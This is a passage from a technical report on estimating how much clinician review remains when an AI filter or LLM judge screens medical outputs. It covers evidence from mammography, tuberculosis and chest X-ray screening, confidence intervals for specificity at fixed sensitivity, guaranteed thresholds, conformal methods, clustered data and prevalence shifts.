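British breast screening offers a partial check, because one centre ran AI alongside its radiologists. Two people read every mammogram there, and a third settles disagreements. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study, which covered 10,889 women screened in Aberdeen in 2023. The live part of the study added work, because senior colleagues looked at the images again when the AI recommended recall and the human readers had decided against it. They re-examined 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found.

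The workload savings were simulated. In the main scenario, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both decided against recall, and the live extra review continued unchanged. De Vries and colleagues calculate that this would detect 10.4% more cancers than routine reading and reduce human readings by up to 31%. For the 31% figure, they assume that one person carries out each extra review, but the centre used two or three, which would lower the saving to 25% or 19%. They also assume that the first reader would work the same way without a human colleague checking their decisions.

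These savings are not comparable with W because a human still reads every mammogram at least once. Even if the AI replaced every second reader, the number of first and second readings would fall by only half. Savings in the Swedish MASAI trial, which did test such a scheme live, are not comparable with W for the same reason. De Vries and colleagues cite its safety analysis of about 80,000 women, in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Reading workload fell by 44%, and the AI-supported arm detected about one more cancer per 1,000 women.

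GEMINI can't yet show the true sensitivity of the AI or the readers, since that requires three years of follow-up for cancers that appear between screening rounds. Its results do show two ways that a forecast can underestimate workload. At the threshold used for the extra review, the AI had flagged 13.0% of cases on older images from the same centre, but it flagged 14.6% in live use, about an eighth more than expected. About a tenth of the mammograms were also of types that the software couldn't process. Staff would have to read all of those in the ordinary way, so a realistic W has to include the cases that a filter can't score.

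### Tuberculosis screening

In tuberculosis screening, the work that remains is laboratory testing. Software scores a chest X-ray, and people who score above the threshold give sputum for a molecular test such as Xpert, which is accurate but expensive. In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) published minimum targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for tests that decide who goes on to molecular testing. Researchers still quote these targets, but WHO has since revised them. Its *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) sets separate minimums for three kinds of test.

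| Type of test | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | W at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only screening step before diagnosis | 90% | 80% | 20.7% |
| One of two screening steps | 90% | 60% | 40.5% |
| Cheap test for places that current tools don't reach | 60% | 98% | 2.6% |

The last column gives W, calculated from the formula, and matches WHO's rounded figures. Under the old target, W would have been 30.6%. In the two-step scheme, the 40% who test positive get a second screening test, such as a chest X-ray, and only 12.5% of the original group reach the diagnostic test.

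WHO derived these figures from a model with two main conditions. The whole process, including the diagnostic test, had to find at least 60% of the people with tuberculosis, and at least 5% of the people sent for diagnosis had to have the disease, because diagnostic tests have mostly been evaluated in groups with about that prevalence. The second condition limits workload to at most 20 diagnostic tests for each true case. The published minimum of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity is slightly looser, since it leads to 23 diagnostic tests per case at 1% prevalence. A limit of 20 would require a specificity of about 83%. At 0.1% prevalence, no test in the model could satisfy both conditions.

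Some papers still use the old target. *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, a 2026 review, gives it as 90% and 70%, while *Head-to-head evaluation of host blood biomarkers for point-of-care TB triage*, published the same year, uses the new 90% and 60%. A claim that a product "meets the WHO target" should therefore state the date of the target and the type of test it covers.

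A fixed sensitivity makes very different tests easy to compare. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* (Menon and Koura, 2025) describes a study by Bosman and colleagues of 1,392 adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa. At 90% sensitivity, the X-ray program CAD4TB had a specificity of 68.2% (95% confidence interval 65.4 to 71.0), and a blood test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, had a specificity of 38.2% (35.3 to 41.1). The blood test would send almost twice as many people without tuberculosis for further testing.

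Bosman's team could find the point at 90% sensitivity after seeing the results, but a clinic has to choose its threshold beforehand. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024) tested a threshold chosen this way. The team set the threshold for Google's tuberculosis model using a pilot of 493 patients at clinics in Zambia, then applied it unchanged to new patients. Everyone gave sputum regardless of their X-ray score, and 192 of the 1,827 patients with a conclusive result had tuberculosis. Sensitivity was 87% (82 to 92) and specificity was 70% (67 to 72), so the model met the old target for specificity but not for sensitivity. These figures give a W of 36%.

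The shortfall was concentrated among patients with HIV, whose tuberculosis often looks unusual on an X-ray. Sensitivity was 82% for them and 90% for patients without HIV. Kazemzadeh and colleagues also had ten radiologists read the same images. The radiologists' average sensitivity was 76%, and the best reached 84%. As with mammograms, the software had to reach a higher sensitivity than experts achieved on the same images.

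A study can't show that it met a required sensitivity if nobody tests the people who score below the threshold. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people in Uganda with the program qXR. For most of the study, they requested sputum only from people who scored at least 0.1 on its scale from 0 to 1. These people were 17% of everyone screened, a light workload compared with the Zambian one. Among those tested, 382 had tuberculosis. The other 43,886 people scored below 0.1, and the number of cases among them is unknown.

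Sung and colleagues had to assume a rate of tuberculosis among the low scorers. If the rate was 0.1%, screening missed about 44 cases, and its estimated sensitivity was 89.9% (86.1 to 92.7). If it was 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, screening missed about 132 cases, and its estimated sensitivity was 74.5% (69.9 to 78.7). The two intervals don't overlap, so the assumed rate affects the estimate more than sampling error does. They prefer the lower rate, which has some support from a Ugandan study that tested everybody.

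In the Ugandan study, Sung and colleagues also set thresholds by the number of tests needed to find one case. For men and women in each of two age groups, they found the score at which about 2% of people would test positive, or one case per 50 tests. This threshold was 0.47 for younger men and 0.89 for older women. Compared with a single threshold of equal specificity, the four thresholds raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9%. The gain is small, but the approach partly answers Van Calster and colleagues' objection to fixed sensitivities, because the thresholds depend on how many tests one more case is worth rather than on a share of cases chosen in advance.

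Specificity at 90% sensitivity can also depend on how researchers define a positive case. Okada, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *Applicability of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection (AI–CAD) for pulmonary tuberculosis*, evaluated a Fujifilm program on 8,386 X-rays from a Cambodian screening campaign. At 90% sensitivity, the program's specificity was 62% when tuberculosis was defined as a positive Xpert test, and 84% when it was defined as an experienced physician's opinion that the X-ray suggested tuberculosis.

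Part of that gap arises because the two comparisons covered different people. The comparison with the physician included everyone, while the comparison with Xpert included only the 1,371 people who had that test, mostly because a doctor had already found their X-ray suspicious. The Xpert comparison therefore left out thousands of easy negatives. The reference standard also affects specificity, and we can't tell from the two figures how much each difference contributed.

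Okada and colleagues report the work that remains. With a threshold that catches 90% of the X-rays the physician thought suggestive, doctors would read 21% of the images, and 15% of participants would need a sputum test. The campaign's doctors had read every image and sent 16% of participants for the test, so nearly all of the saving is in reading. Menon and Koura later described these results as a reduction by 21% in reading and by 15% in testing, which understates the 79% saving in reading. A paper that reports workload should specify whether a percentage is the work remaining or the work saved.

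### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Other chest X-ray software is designed to identify normal images so that radiologists don't have to report them. An abnormality it misses could be a harmless scar or an early tumour. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, ran a commercial program on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Three chest radiologists sorted the images into five categories, from normal to critical, and their majority view was the reference standard. The program's AUC was 0.92.

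At a cautious threshold, the program kept 95% of all abnormal images for reading, and 99% of those with urgent or critical findings. It cleared only 314 images, and W was 81%. The saving was 15% of the total workload, which includes the bedside, children's and incomplete X-rays that the program did not process.

The program's saving was small mainly because 71% of the X-rays were abnormal. Even a perfect filter with 95% sensitivity would have left radiologists 68% of the images to read. The program achieved about half of the possible reduction, a relative saving of 0.51. Mirai's relative saving at a similar sensitivity was only 0.32, yet it would spare radiologists 36% of their mammograms because almost all mammograms are normal.

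The result also depends on how serious a finding must be to count. Many of the abnormal X-rays showed only findings such as a pacemaker or a calcified aorta. If only findings that the radiologists considered clinically relevant or worse count as positive, the cautious threshold catches 844 of 859, or 98%. The program's default threshold leaves 55% of the images to read and catches 87% of these positives, compared with 74% under the broader definition.

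*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) studied an easier population, since 88% of its 522 X-rays were normal. The images came from general practice and outpatient referrals at an English hospital trust, two radiologists agreed on the labels, and most of the authors worked for the software's maker. At the manufacturer's threshold, the software flagged 33% of the X-rays and caught 62 of the 64 abnormal ones. One of the two it missed showed a lung cancer. A threshold low enough to catch both would have cut specificity from 76% to 52%, and radiologists would have had to read 110 more X-rays to find them. Kumar and colleagues could identify that threshold only because they knew which two images the software had missed.

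*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of this kind and tabulates their counts of true and false positives and negatives, most of which it reconstructs from published percentages. The next table uses those counts for a South Korean health-screening study by Yoo, a Singapore hospital study by Sridharan and a Danish hospital study by Plesner, along with the two studies above.

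| Study | Share abnormal | Sensitivity | W | W for a perfect filter at that sensitivity | Relative saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 12% | 96.9% | 33% | 12% | 0.75 |
| Yoo | 11% | 97.2% | 57% | 11% | 0.46 |
| Sridharan | 61% | 97.6% | 71% | 59% | 0.68 |
| Schalekamp and colleagues | 71% | 95.0% | 81% | 68% | 0.51 |
| Plesner | 72% | 99.1% | 91% | 71% | 0.27 |

Plesner's study has the highest sensitivity and the smallest saving. Radiologists would still read more than nine in ten X-rays. The high share of abnormal images explains much of the small saving, but the relative saving is also the lowest in the table, so the strict threshold also reduced the saving. Yoo's and Kumar's populations had similar shares of abnormal images, yet their workloads differ by 24 percentage points. The studies used different programs and different definitions of "normal", and either could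 explain the gap.

The review by Vasilev and colleagues reports the share of X-rays that each program "autonomously sorted", with a weighted average of 42.3%. That average mixes shares of all X-rays with shares of normal X-rays. For Plesner's study, the review lists 28.0%, which is the share of normal X-rays that the program cleared, but the program cleared only 8.5% of all X-rays. A high share also means little without a required sensitivity. In one Indian study of about a million X-rays, the software cleared 99.8% but missed a third of the abnormal images. The review nevertheless concludes that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Only two of its 11 studies were prospective. The larger of those was by the review's lead author and reported a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false positives in 575,549 X-rays.

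### Screening papers for systematic reviews

Literature screening is the closest precedent for an LLM judge, because both screen text and pass flagged items to an expert reader. Researchers usually require 95% recall and most often report work saved over sampling at that level. A paper counts as relevant if human reviewers chose to include it, so the software is measured against the judgment of the people whose work it is meant to reduce.

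Studies normally calculate work saved at 95% recall by choosing a threshold in hindsight, on papers that are already labelled. A team starting a new review has no labels, so it can't tell when it has reached 95%. A threshold from an earlier review may not help much, because the topic and the share of relevant papers are different. Kazemzadeh and colleagues' result shows how a threshold fixed in advance can miss its target even when the clinics and the disease stay the same. If a language model only sorts papers into a few groups, as in the 2026 study of auxiliary uncertainty signals, there may be no threshold that gives 95% recall.

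A miss also has different consequences in literature screening. A systematic review combines many studies, so its conclusion may hold even if screening misses a small one, whereas each incomplete medical answer goes to a particular patient. The 95% convention is useful for comparing screening tools, but 95% sensitivity may not be safe for a filter on medical answers.

### Where the required figures come from

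WHO gives the most explicit justification. Its model connects a test's accuracy to the cases found and the diagnostic tests needed, so a country that disagrees with the result can change the inputs. The inputs still depend partly on judgment. An expert group settled the targets through a survey, defining consensus as 80% agreement, and then took public comments. WHO also relaxed its condition for the cheap, highly specific test, which finds only 50% of cases once the diagnostic step is included, because such a test could reach people who would otherwise not be screened.

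Bernstein and colleagues suggest judging a filter against ordinary care and accepting it if it causes no net increase in missed cancers. This avoids choosing an arbitrary percentage, but it requires knowing how many cases human readers miss. The benchmark also depends on what the service does now. If clinicians currently read every chatbot answer, any omission they would have caught in an answer the filter screens out is a loss. If they read none, a filter with 70% sensitivity is an improvement, provided they recognise the omissions in the answers it sends them.

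The chest X-ray studies have the weakest justification for their sensitivity figures. Schalekamp and colleagues chose the cautious threshold from the ROC curve of the same images they then used to measure the workload saving. They call the result clinically acceptable, partly because radiologists also miss findings. That threshold gave 99% sensitivity for urgent findings, which nobody had required in advance. Kumar and colleagues used the manufacturer's setting. In literature screening, 95% sensitivity is a convention.

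Tuberculosis researchers also do the most to report uncertainty in the remaining work. Bosman's and Okada's teams both give intervals for specificity at 90% sensitivity, which is nearly an interval for W. Bernstein and colleagues give intervals for the false omission rate and for the share of retained mammograms without cancer. Kumar and colleagues give an interval for sensitivity. They had only 64 abnormal X-rays, so the interval runs from 89.2% to 99.6%, which means their filter could miss about one abnormal image in ten or almost none.

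WHO guidance recommends that a tuberculosis program choose its target sensitivity, set the threshold on local data, and then run a short prospective study on the people it routinely screens, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026). The study should confirm that the threshold reaches the target and count the resulting confirmatory tests. Nguyen and colleagues add that programs should repeat the check after any substantial software update. In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, a study in South Africa and Lesotho, the appropriate threshold differed between two versions of the CAD4TB software and between groups of patients.

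## Putting a confidence interval on the review workload

A workload figure is an estimate, and another sample of answers would give a different one. Suppose clinicians have labelled 540 answers, 184 as incomplete and 356 as complete, which is roughly the split in MedExpert, a dataset used by DeLucia and colleagues. To find W at 90% sensitivity, a researcher lowers the threshold until the judge flags 166 of the 184 incomplete answers, then counts how many of the 356 complete answers it also flags. An ordinary binomial interval around that count leaves out the uncertainty in the threshold, which was set using the same sample of answers.

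That interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the threshold as known. The researcher estimated it from 184 incomplete answers, and a different 184 would have given a different threshold. If no two answers have the same score, the true sensitivity of a threshold that catches 166 of 184 follows a beta distribution with parameters 166 and 19, whatever the judge's ROC curve looks like. The true sensitivity averages 89.7% and lies between about 85% and 94% in 95% of samples, and the false-positive rate changes with it.

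### The variance at a fixed sensitivity

Linnet proposed a way to allow for the estimated threshold in 1987, and Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, write out the general formula. Adapted to a fixed sensitivity, the large-sample variance of the estimated f is

f(1 − f)/n₀ + s² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁,

where n₀ is the number of complete answers, n₁ is the number of incomplete ones, and s is the slope of f against Se. The slope is how many percentage points f rises for each extra point of sensitivity near the threshold. The ordinary binomial variance is f(1 − f)/n₀, and the rest comes from the threshold.

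For a judge that scores at random, f and Se are both 0.9 and the slope is 1. The variance of f is 0.09/356 + 0.09/184, so its standard error is 2.7 percentage points. f affects W only through the complete answers, which are 66% of the sample, so the standard error of W is 1.8 points. A random judge could easily produce a W from 86% to 94% on this sample. The binomial interval would extend only 2.1 points on either side of the estimate and would contain the true value about 75% of the time.

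The slope matters much more for some judges. The table applies the formula to the wide and narrow judges from the earlier example, which both have an AUC of 0.85.

| At 90% sensitivity, with 184 incomplete and 356 complete answers | Chance judge | Wide judge | Narrow judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Slope of f against Se | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Standard error of f, ignoring the threshold | 1.6 points | 2.6 points | 2.4 points |
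| Standard error of f, in full | 2.7 points | 10.1 points | 3.3 points |
| W at 34% prevalence | 90% | 70% | 51% |
| Approximate 95% interval for W | 86% to 94% | 57% to 83% | 46% to 55% |

The wide judge's workload is three times as uncertain as the narrow judge's, even though the samples are the same size. Over 90% of the variance in the wide judge's f comes from the 184 incomplete answers, so labelling thousands more complete ones would barely reduce the uncertainty.

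These intervals treat prevalence as known. If the researcher estimates it from the same random sample of N answers, the variance of W increases by (Se − f)² × π(1 − π)/N. This added term is zero for a chance judge, but it raises the narrow judge's standard error from 2.2 to 2.5 points.

### Intervals from research on diagnostic tests

Most statistical papers on this problem fix specificity and estimate sensitivity, but evaluating a filter requires fixing sensitivity and estimating specificity. Dowd, Blette and colleagues (2024) show in *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* that swapping the two groups and reversing the direction of the scores turns one problem into the other. Their method takes a threshold from healthy patients and counts the sick patients beyond it. For a filter, the researcher takes the threshold from the incomplete answers and counts the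 complete answers on its unflagged side. An estimate of sensitivity at 90% specificity then becomes an estimate of specificity at 90% sensitivity, and f is one minus that specificity.

Dowd and colleagues also tested how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true value. They simulated normally distributed scores for two groups of 60, with an AUC of about 0.86. Here are their results with the groups exchanged.

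| Required sensitivity | True f | Coverage of the binomial (Wilson) interval | Coverage of the bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | 10% | 89% | 98% |
| 83.5% | 30% | 78% | 97% |
| 93.3% | 50% | 72% | 96% |
| 97.9% | 70% | 60% | 91% |
| 99.7% | 90% | 37% | 40% |

The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, works well unless the required sensitivity is extreme. At 99.7%, the filter is allowed to miss only 0.16 of an answer out of 60, and resampling cannot locate the threshold for that sensitivity, however many times it is repeated.

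Linnet's formula is hard to use directly because the slope is the ratio of the heights of the two score distributions at the threshold, and a small sample gives a poor estimate of either height. Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000) introduced the bootstrap for this problem in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity of a Quantitative Diagnostic Test*. They resampled the scores using BCa, a version of the bootstrap that adjusts the ends of the interval for bias and skew. Their interval was more accurate than Linnet's when scores were not normally distributed.

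Zhou and Qin found that BCa can still have poor coverage when the test is accurate and the sample is small. With 20 cases in each group, a required sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 95% (again with the groups exchanged), the interval contained the true value in only 62.5% of simulations. With 50 cases in each group, coverage rose to 86%. Their own interval, BTII, had coverage of 84% with 20 cases per group and 96% with 50. In each resample, BTII adds about two successes and two failures to the group being counted, which keeps the estimate away from 0% and 100%. The interval is the average of the resampled estimates, plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation.

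One of their real examples shows how BCa can fail. A skin-microscopy score had an estimated sensitivity of 71% for melanoma at 90% specificity, based on 21 melanomas and 51 benign lesions. The BCa interval ran from 100% to 100%, so it excluded the 71% estimate. The BTII interval ran from 29% to 93%.

Zhou and Qin also call BTII unsatisfactory for small samples when the true value is 95% or more. *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates* (2011) reports that intervals based on a smoothed curve had better coverage in that range. The problem hardly affects weak judges, whose specificity at 90% sensitivity is far below 95%. But the true values in Zhou and Qin's simulations went no lower than 55%, so the simulations don't show how BTII would perform for a chance judge, whose specificity is 10%. *A better confidence interval for the sensitivity at a fixed level* (Shan,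 2017) proposes two intervals that generally did better than BTII in simulations.

Huang, Parakati and colleagues (2023) extended the score interval, which works well for simple proportions, to this problem. An ordinary (Wald) interval adds a margin on each side of the estimate. A score interval tests each possible value, using the variance that value would imply, and keeps the values that the test does not reject. Huang and colleagues also developed an "exact" bootstrap, which calculates the resampling distribution directly, without random draws.

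*Estimating Specificity at Controlled Sensitivity, or Vice Versa* (Huang, 2024) documents software for these methods that fixes sensitivity by default, so the user doesn't need to swap the cases and controls. In a simulated example with 100 cases and 100 controls whose average scores are one standard deviation apart, the estimated specificity at 95% sensitivity is 30%, with a score confidence interval of 17% to 47%. About two-thirds of the estimate's variance comes from the threshold.

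### A bootstrap that finds the threshold again

For 184 incomplete and 356 complete answers to separate questions, a researcher can compute a basic bootstrap interval in four steps:

1. Draw 184 answers at random, with replacement, from the incomplete ones, and 356 in the same way from the complete ones.
2. Find the threshold again, as the strictest one that flags at least 90% of the resampled incomplete answers. Use the same rule for tied scores as in the main analysis.
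3. Calculate f at that threshold and put it into the formula for W.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of W.

Step 2 is easy to leave out, but keeping the original threshold throughout gives roughly the binomial interval again. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference* (2026) reports simulations of a related mistake, in which keeping one estimated parameter fixed across the resamples can produce intervals with substantially too little coverage.

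The program pROC automates these steps for specificity at a given sensitivity. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, advise 10,000 resamples for a fair estimate of the second significant digit, since the default of 2,000 is good only for the first. They also warn that fixing the threshold gives a different interval from fixing the sensitivity or specificity. In their data on patients with brain haemorrhage, the sensitivity of a neurological score had an interval of 26% to 54% at one fixed threshold, and 33% to 69% at a fixed specificity of 90%, where the threshold could vary.

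If the 540 answers are a random sample of real traffic and the interval for W should include the uncertainty in prevalence, the researcher should resample all 540 as one group instead of keeping the two groups at their original sizes. To compare two judges that scored the same answers, the researcher should calculate both workloads on each resample and report a confidence interval for the difference.

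A coarse scale can make the interval very wide. With the invented five-level judge, flagging scores of 3 or below catches fewer than 90% of the incomplete answers in about four resamples out of ten. In those resamples, a service that flags whole levels must also flag the 4s, which raises W from about 36% to 73%. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from roughly a third to three-quarters of all answers. This width reflects real uncertainty, because another labelled sample might well have led the service to either threshold.

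### A threshold that reaches 90% with confidence

An interval for W at 90% sensitivity describes a point on the judge's ROC curve, but it does not guarantee that the chosen threshold will catch 90% of omissions in use. A threshold that catches 166 of 184 omissions in the sample has a 52% chance of a true sensitivity below 90%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found the same problem in a simulation. They set the threshold on each of 1,000 simulated datasets so that the rate of the more serious type of error in the data was at most 5%, but the true rate was within that limit only about half the time.

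To claim that a threshold reaches 90% sensitivity with 95% confidence, a service needs a stricter rule. Tong and colleagues choose the threshold from the ranked scores of the cases that matter most, here the incomplete answers. The service may miss at most m of them, where m is the largest number for which

P(X ≤ m) ≤ 0.05, with X binomial (n₁ trials, probability 0.1).

If the true miss rate were above 10%, m or fewer misses would happen at most 5% of the time. For 184 incomplete answers, m is 11, because a 10% miss rate would produce 11 or fewer misses about 4% of the time and 12 or fewer about 7% of the time. The threshold therefore has to catch at least 173 of the 184, or 94%. The smallest sample that can support a claim that the miss rate is at most 10% is 29 incomplete answers with no misses, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7% and 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%.

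The rule assumes nothing about the shape of the score distributions. If scores tie and the service flags every answer at the tied score, the guarantee still holds but is more conservative than necessary. The guarantee requires that nobody used these answers to develop the judge, for instance as examples in its prompt.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, derived the same rule for legal document review, where a court may expect evidence that a search found 80% of the relevant documents. They stress that overshooting the target adds review work, especially when samples are small. The next table shows this effect for a 90% requirement, using the wide and narrow judges at 5% prevalence. The true sensitivity is an average over possible samples, and each W is the workload at that average.

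| Labelled incomplete answers | Misses allowed | Average true sensitivity | W, wide judge | W, narrow judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 96.7% | 91% | 43% |
| 61 | 2 | 95.2% | 85% | 40% |
| 103 | 5 | 94.2% | 80% | 38% |
| 184 | 11 | 93.5% | 77% | 37% |
| 500 | 38 | 92.2% | 71% | 36% |
| No limit | 10% | 90% | 61% | 33% |

With 184 incomplete answers, the guarantee requires reading about 4 extra answers in every 100 for the narrow judge and 16 for the wide one. Labelling more incomplete answers reduces this extra reading. In one of Lewis and colleagues' experiments, with a target of 80%, the highest total cost over 100 repetitions was 14 times higher with 14 labelled positives than with 30.

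With 29 to 45 labelled incomplete answers, the rule allows no misses, so each extra one can only make the threshold stricter. With 46, the rule allows one miss. Lewis and colleagues point out that samples allowing no misses are also fragile, because a single labelling error can have large consequences. If a clinician wrongly marks one good answer as incomplete and the judge scores it highly, the service may have to send nearly everything for review.

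Once the service has fixed its threshold, it can measure W without labels by running the judge on ordinary traffic and calculating the share of answers flagged. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about how many omissions the filter catches.

### Conformal thresholds for LLM judges

Machine-learning researchers reach similar rules through conformal methods, which use a labelled calibration set to choose a threshold with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the distribution of the data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes two such methods. One of them, Learn-Then-Test, tests the hypothesis that the error rate at a candidate threshold is too high, and accepts the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis. Using an exact binomial test on missed omissions, and working down from the most cautious threshold, Learn-Then-Test gives the same 11 misses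 among 184.

Conformal risk control usually limits the expected error, which is a weaker guarantee. A threshold with m misses among 184 has an average true sensitivity of (184 − m)/185, so the average stays above 90% with up to 17 misses. But if 17 misses are allowed, about four calibration samples in ten would give a threshold with a true sensitivity below 90%. The stricter rule is probably better for a service that calibrates once and uses the result for a year.

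Which error the method limits also matters. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates an LLM judge on human labels so that, with high confidence, no more than a chosen share of the verdicts it gives are wrong. Cases where the judge is too uncertain go to a human. If 5% of answers are incomplete, a judge that passes every answer as complete would meet a 5% limit while catching no omissions. *Taming Variability* (2025) uses a judge's score to decide which outputs to let through, and limits the expected severity of the bad ones that pass, averaged over all outputs. When bad outputs are rare, a judge can meet this limit too without catching them. To guarantee sensitivity, a service has to calibrate on the incomplete answers alone.

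Both conformal thresholds and the order-statistic rule assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases (formally, that the two are exchangeable). *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) notes that the guarantee can fail when the data change, and suggests monitoring the thresholds over a rolling window and recalibrating when they drift. Finding a new threshold takes little computation, but a medical service would also need clinicians to label new answers.

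### Several answers to the same question

The calculations so far treat the 540 answers in MedExpert as independent, but they are not, because five models each answered the same 108 questions. If a judge overlooks a missing warning in one answer to a question about a drug, it may well overlook the same omission in the other four. Five answers to one question therefore provide less information than answers to five different questions.

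The usual measure of this loss is the design effect,

D = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ,

where k is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between the judge's results on answers to the same question. Dividing the number of answers by D gives the effective sample size. With five answers and a correlation of 0.2, D is 1.8, so 184 incomplete answers are worth about 102 independent ones. The standard error of W for a chance judge rises from 1.8 to 2.4 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 3.1.

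These figures are probably too pessimistic. Most questions will not have five incomplete answers, so the groups that determine the threshold are smaller than five. And if a judge gives low scores to every answer to a question, complete or not, the errors in f and in the threshold partly cancel. The formula can't account for this without more information, but a bootstrap that resamples whole questions does so automatically.

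Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020) describe that method in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, for studies in which each patient contributes two eyes. They group patients by how many eyes they contribute and how many are diseased, then resample patients within each group, keeping all of each sampled patient's eyes. For MedExpert, a researcher would group the 108 questions by how many of their five answers are incomplete, then resample questions within each group. This replaces step 1 of the recipe above and keeps the totals at 184 and 356.

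Ying and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for sensitivity using data from 100 infants screened for an eye disease of premature babies. The interval was 22.4 points wide when they treated the eyes as independent and 23.9 points wide when they resampled infants. The difference is small, but each infant had only two eyes. Using only the left eyes or only the right eyes avoids assuming that an infant's two eyes are independent, but the intervals are much wider, at 35.2 and 30.8 points.

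The order-statistic rule also needs independent cases. The simplest valid fix is to pick one answer per question at random. In MedExpert, that would leave about 37 incomplete answers, too few for the rule to allow any misses. A researcher could instead apply the rule to the effective sample size of 102 incomplete answers, which allows four misses, or 4%, compared with 6% for the full 184. This result is approximate because the binomial calculation no longer holds exactly.

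### How many answers to label

The number of incomplete answers is usually the limiting factor, and nobody knows which answers are incomplete before labelling them. At 5% prevalence, clinicians have to label about 20 answers to find each one. For a random sample of traffic and a 95% interval of plus or minus d around W, the variance formula gives

n₁ = (1.96 × (1 − π) / d)² × [s² × Se(1 − Se) + f(1 − f) × π/(1 − π)].

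Estimating W to within 5 points at 90% sensitivity and 5% prevalence requires about 140 incomplete answers for the narrow judge, or 2,800 labelled answers in total. For the wide judge, it requires about 2,400 incomplete answers, or 49,000 labelled answers. A chance judge requires slightly fewer than the narrow judge. These figures assume that answers are independent and prevalence is known. A study with several answers per question should multiply them by the design effect.

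A team needs pilot data to estimate the slope. Dividing the difference between f at 85% sensitivity and f at 95% by 10 points gives a rough value. If the slope is steep, improving the judge or reconsidering the required sensitivity may take less effort than labeling tens of thousands of answers.

A guaranteed threshold requires at least 29 independent incomplete answers, but a sample of 100 to 200 avoids much of the unnecessary reading. Finding that many at 5% prevalence means labelling 2,000 to 4,000 answers. If the budget is fixed, clinicians should label one answer to each of many questions before they label several answers to the same question. None of these calculations accounts for labelling errors, although *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adapts the order-statistic rule to labels with known error rates.

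## Carrying a workload figure to a population with a different prevalence

A confidence interval for W describes what would happen with another sample of the same kind of answers, but live traffic may differ. In the two datasets that DeLucia and colleagues used, 34% and 77% of the answers were incomplete. Both rates depend on how the researchers defined a complete answer. An answer in MedExpert counted as complete if its worst omission was mild, while one in HealthBench had to meet at least three-quarters of the clinicians' criteria.

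A working service may see far fewer incomplete answers. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), annotators marked omissions in 124 (3.7%) of 3,368 mental health chatbot replies. The paper describes such low rates as typical of deployment, although its quality filtering and its rule of unanimous agreement also affected which examples were included. The rate also depends on the model that writes the answers. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical consultations, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% of cases for one model and 24.6% for another, and most severe errors were omissions.

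### If the ROC curve stays the same

Suppose first that the judge separates complete from incomplete answers equally well everywhere, so that only prevalence changes. The workload formula can then be rearranged as

W = f + π × (Se − f).

W rises linearly with prevalence, from f when no answers are incomplete to Se when all of them are. The slope, Se − f, is Youden's J. The table shows W at 90% sensitivity for judges whose scores for complete and incomplete answers follow two normal distributions of equal variance. The highest AUC that DeLucia and colleagues found was 0.66, excluding one setting whose results they consider inflated.

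| Judge | f | W at 5% prevalence | W at 34% | W at 77% | Relative saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| AUC 0.66 | 76% | 76% | 81% | 87% | 0.16 |
| AUC 0.85 | 43% | 45% | 59% | 79% | 0.53 |
| AUC 0.95 | 15% | 19% | 40% | 73% | 0.84 |
| Perfect | 0% | 4.5% | 31% | 69% | 1 |

At 77% prevalence, even the judge with an AUC of 0.95 leaves clinicians nearly three-quarters of the answers to read. The judge with an AUC of 0.66 leaves only 14 percentage points more, compared with 58 points more at 5% prevalence. A poor W on a dataset like HealthBench is therefore weak evidence against a judge, because a good judge would also have a poor W there. The same W on MedExpert is stronger evidence, because a good judge could halve the reading there.

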